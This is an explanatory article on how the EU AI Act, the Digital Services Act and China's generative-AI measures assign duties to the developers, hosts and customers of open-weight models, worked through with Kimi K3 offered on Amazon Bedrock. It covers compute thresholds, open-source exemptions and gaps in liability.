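The EU's AI Act gives specific duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes providers based outside the EU and those that offer the model for free. The 2026 amendments to the Act mainly changed other parts, including the dates for its rules on high-risk uses.

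Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers must normally do three other things:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere

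Providers of open-source models are exempt from these last three duties. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies above a certain size to get a separate one. Some models that people call open source would therefore not qualify, even though their weights are public. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the exemption doesn't require developers to describe their training data in detail.

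A provider loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, though the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model from theft and tampering, though this duty makes less sense when anyone can download the weights.

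Kimi K3 has probably crossed this line. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active parameter and each token. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would reach the threshold at:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2, a much smaller model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so it probably used at least 16 trillion for Kimi K3. This is an estimate, not a finding by the Commission.

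The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Enterprise DNA notes. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though Moonshot could not fully comply with a recall of Kimi K3.

### When a host or customer becomes a provider

A company that changes a model can become the provider of the changed version, depending on how much computing the change takes. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Microsoft's own framework uses the same thresholds.

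Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model will reach that threshold. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on a billion tokens would take about 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations, less than one five-thousandth of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals would probably take far fewer, so someone who makes the most dangerous changes may not count as a new provider. Hosts that round the weights to save memory also stay well below the threshold, even if the model's answers get worse.

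Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can also become a model's provider by building the model into a product and selling it in the EU, if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release. A small company could then be responsible for documenting the training of a model it had only downloaded. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

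Merely hosting a model doesn't make a company its provider. Under the guidelines, for example, a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's online repository is still the provider. The Act also gives duties to importers and distributors, but it defines both roles in terms of AI systems, not models. A model is one component of a system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot. If AWS put Kimi K3 inside an AWS-branded chatbot, AWS would be the provider of that system.

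The Digital Services Act also covers hosts, which store information for other people. Hugging Face fits this description well because users upload the models. It must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain its decision when it removes something. It isn't liable for illegal files it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of them. The Act forbids governments from requiring it to monitor everything that users upload. Because Hugging Face also distributes users' files to the public, it must offer a way to appeal its decisions. These rules could apply to a model made for producing child abuse images, but an ordinary model is not illegal content merely because somebody might misuse it.

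The law is less clear about model catalogues such as Amazon Bedrock. AWS chooses the models in Bedrock itself, so they aren't simply files stored at a customer's request. The customer supplies the prompts, but the model generates the answers, and the Digital Services Act doesn't specify whether the host is storing those answers for the customer or producing them itself. That distinction could determine whether AWS is protected from liability for a harmful answer.

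### China's rules on services and exports

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have applied to companies that offer it as a service to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawful training data, keep output within the government's content rules and act against users who break the law. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

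The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the Chinese public. Moonshot must follow them for its own chatbot, and so must any other company that runs Kimi K3 in a public chatbot, even though it didn't train the model. China therefore holds the operator responsible in cases where the EU's rules on models apply mainly to the developer.

Chinese standards guidance also covers open-source models. Companies may have to follow such guidance in practice if regulators or large customers expect it, even though it isn't law.

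In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. These controls could greatly affect open-weight developers, because publishing weights on an international site makes them available abroad. The effect would depend on whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking counts as a hacking tool. In November Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was good at hacking.

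### A Chinese model on an American cloud in Europe

Suppose that AWS offers Kimi K3 to customers in the EU without changing it, and that the homework company, now based in France, uses it in its app. Moonshot is the model's provider, AWS is the host and the homework company is the provider of the finished AI system. The main duties are:

| Who has the duty | What it must do | To whom it owes this | Law |
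|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | The Commission and the public | AI Act |
| Moonshot, if Kimi K3 has systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and appoint an EU representative | The Commission | AI Act |
| Moonshot, if it has lost the open-source exemption | Explain the model's abilities and limits | The homework company | AI Act |
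| AWS | Process pupils' personal data only as the company instructs, and keep it secure | The homework company | General Data Protection Regulation |
| AWS | Report significant security incidents in its cloud | National authorities | NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive |
| Homework company | Make sure pupils know they are dealing with AI, and use their data lawfully | The pupils | AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation |

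If the app also graded pupils' work in a way that affected their education, it could count as high-risk, and the homework company would have many more duties. Under the 2026 amendment, those duties don't apply until December 2027.

Neither the United States nor China adds many requirements in this case. The American framework leaves out Chinese open-weight models, and the accord doesn't cover AWS. The Chinese measures don't apply to a service that AWS offers only in Europe.

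The AI Act requires Moonshot to report serious incidents involving Kimi K3, but Moonshot can't see what customers do with the model on Bedrock. If AWS found a customer using it to attack a hospital, AWS could suspend the account, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to tell Moonshot. The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement could include such a requirement, but its terms aren't public.

The Act is also unclear about what happens if Moonshot ignores its duties. AWS has no express duty to check, before listing the model, that Moonshot has published its training summary or notified the Commission. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, the order would be addressed to Moonshot, not AWS. AWS would probably drop the model anyway to avoid a dispute with regulators. The homework company could then download the weights and run them on rented machines, and the Act does not make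 clear whether it would have to stop.
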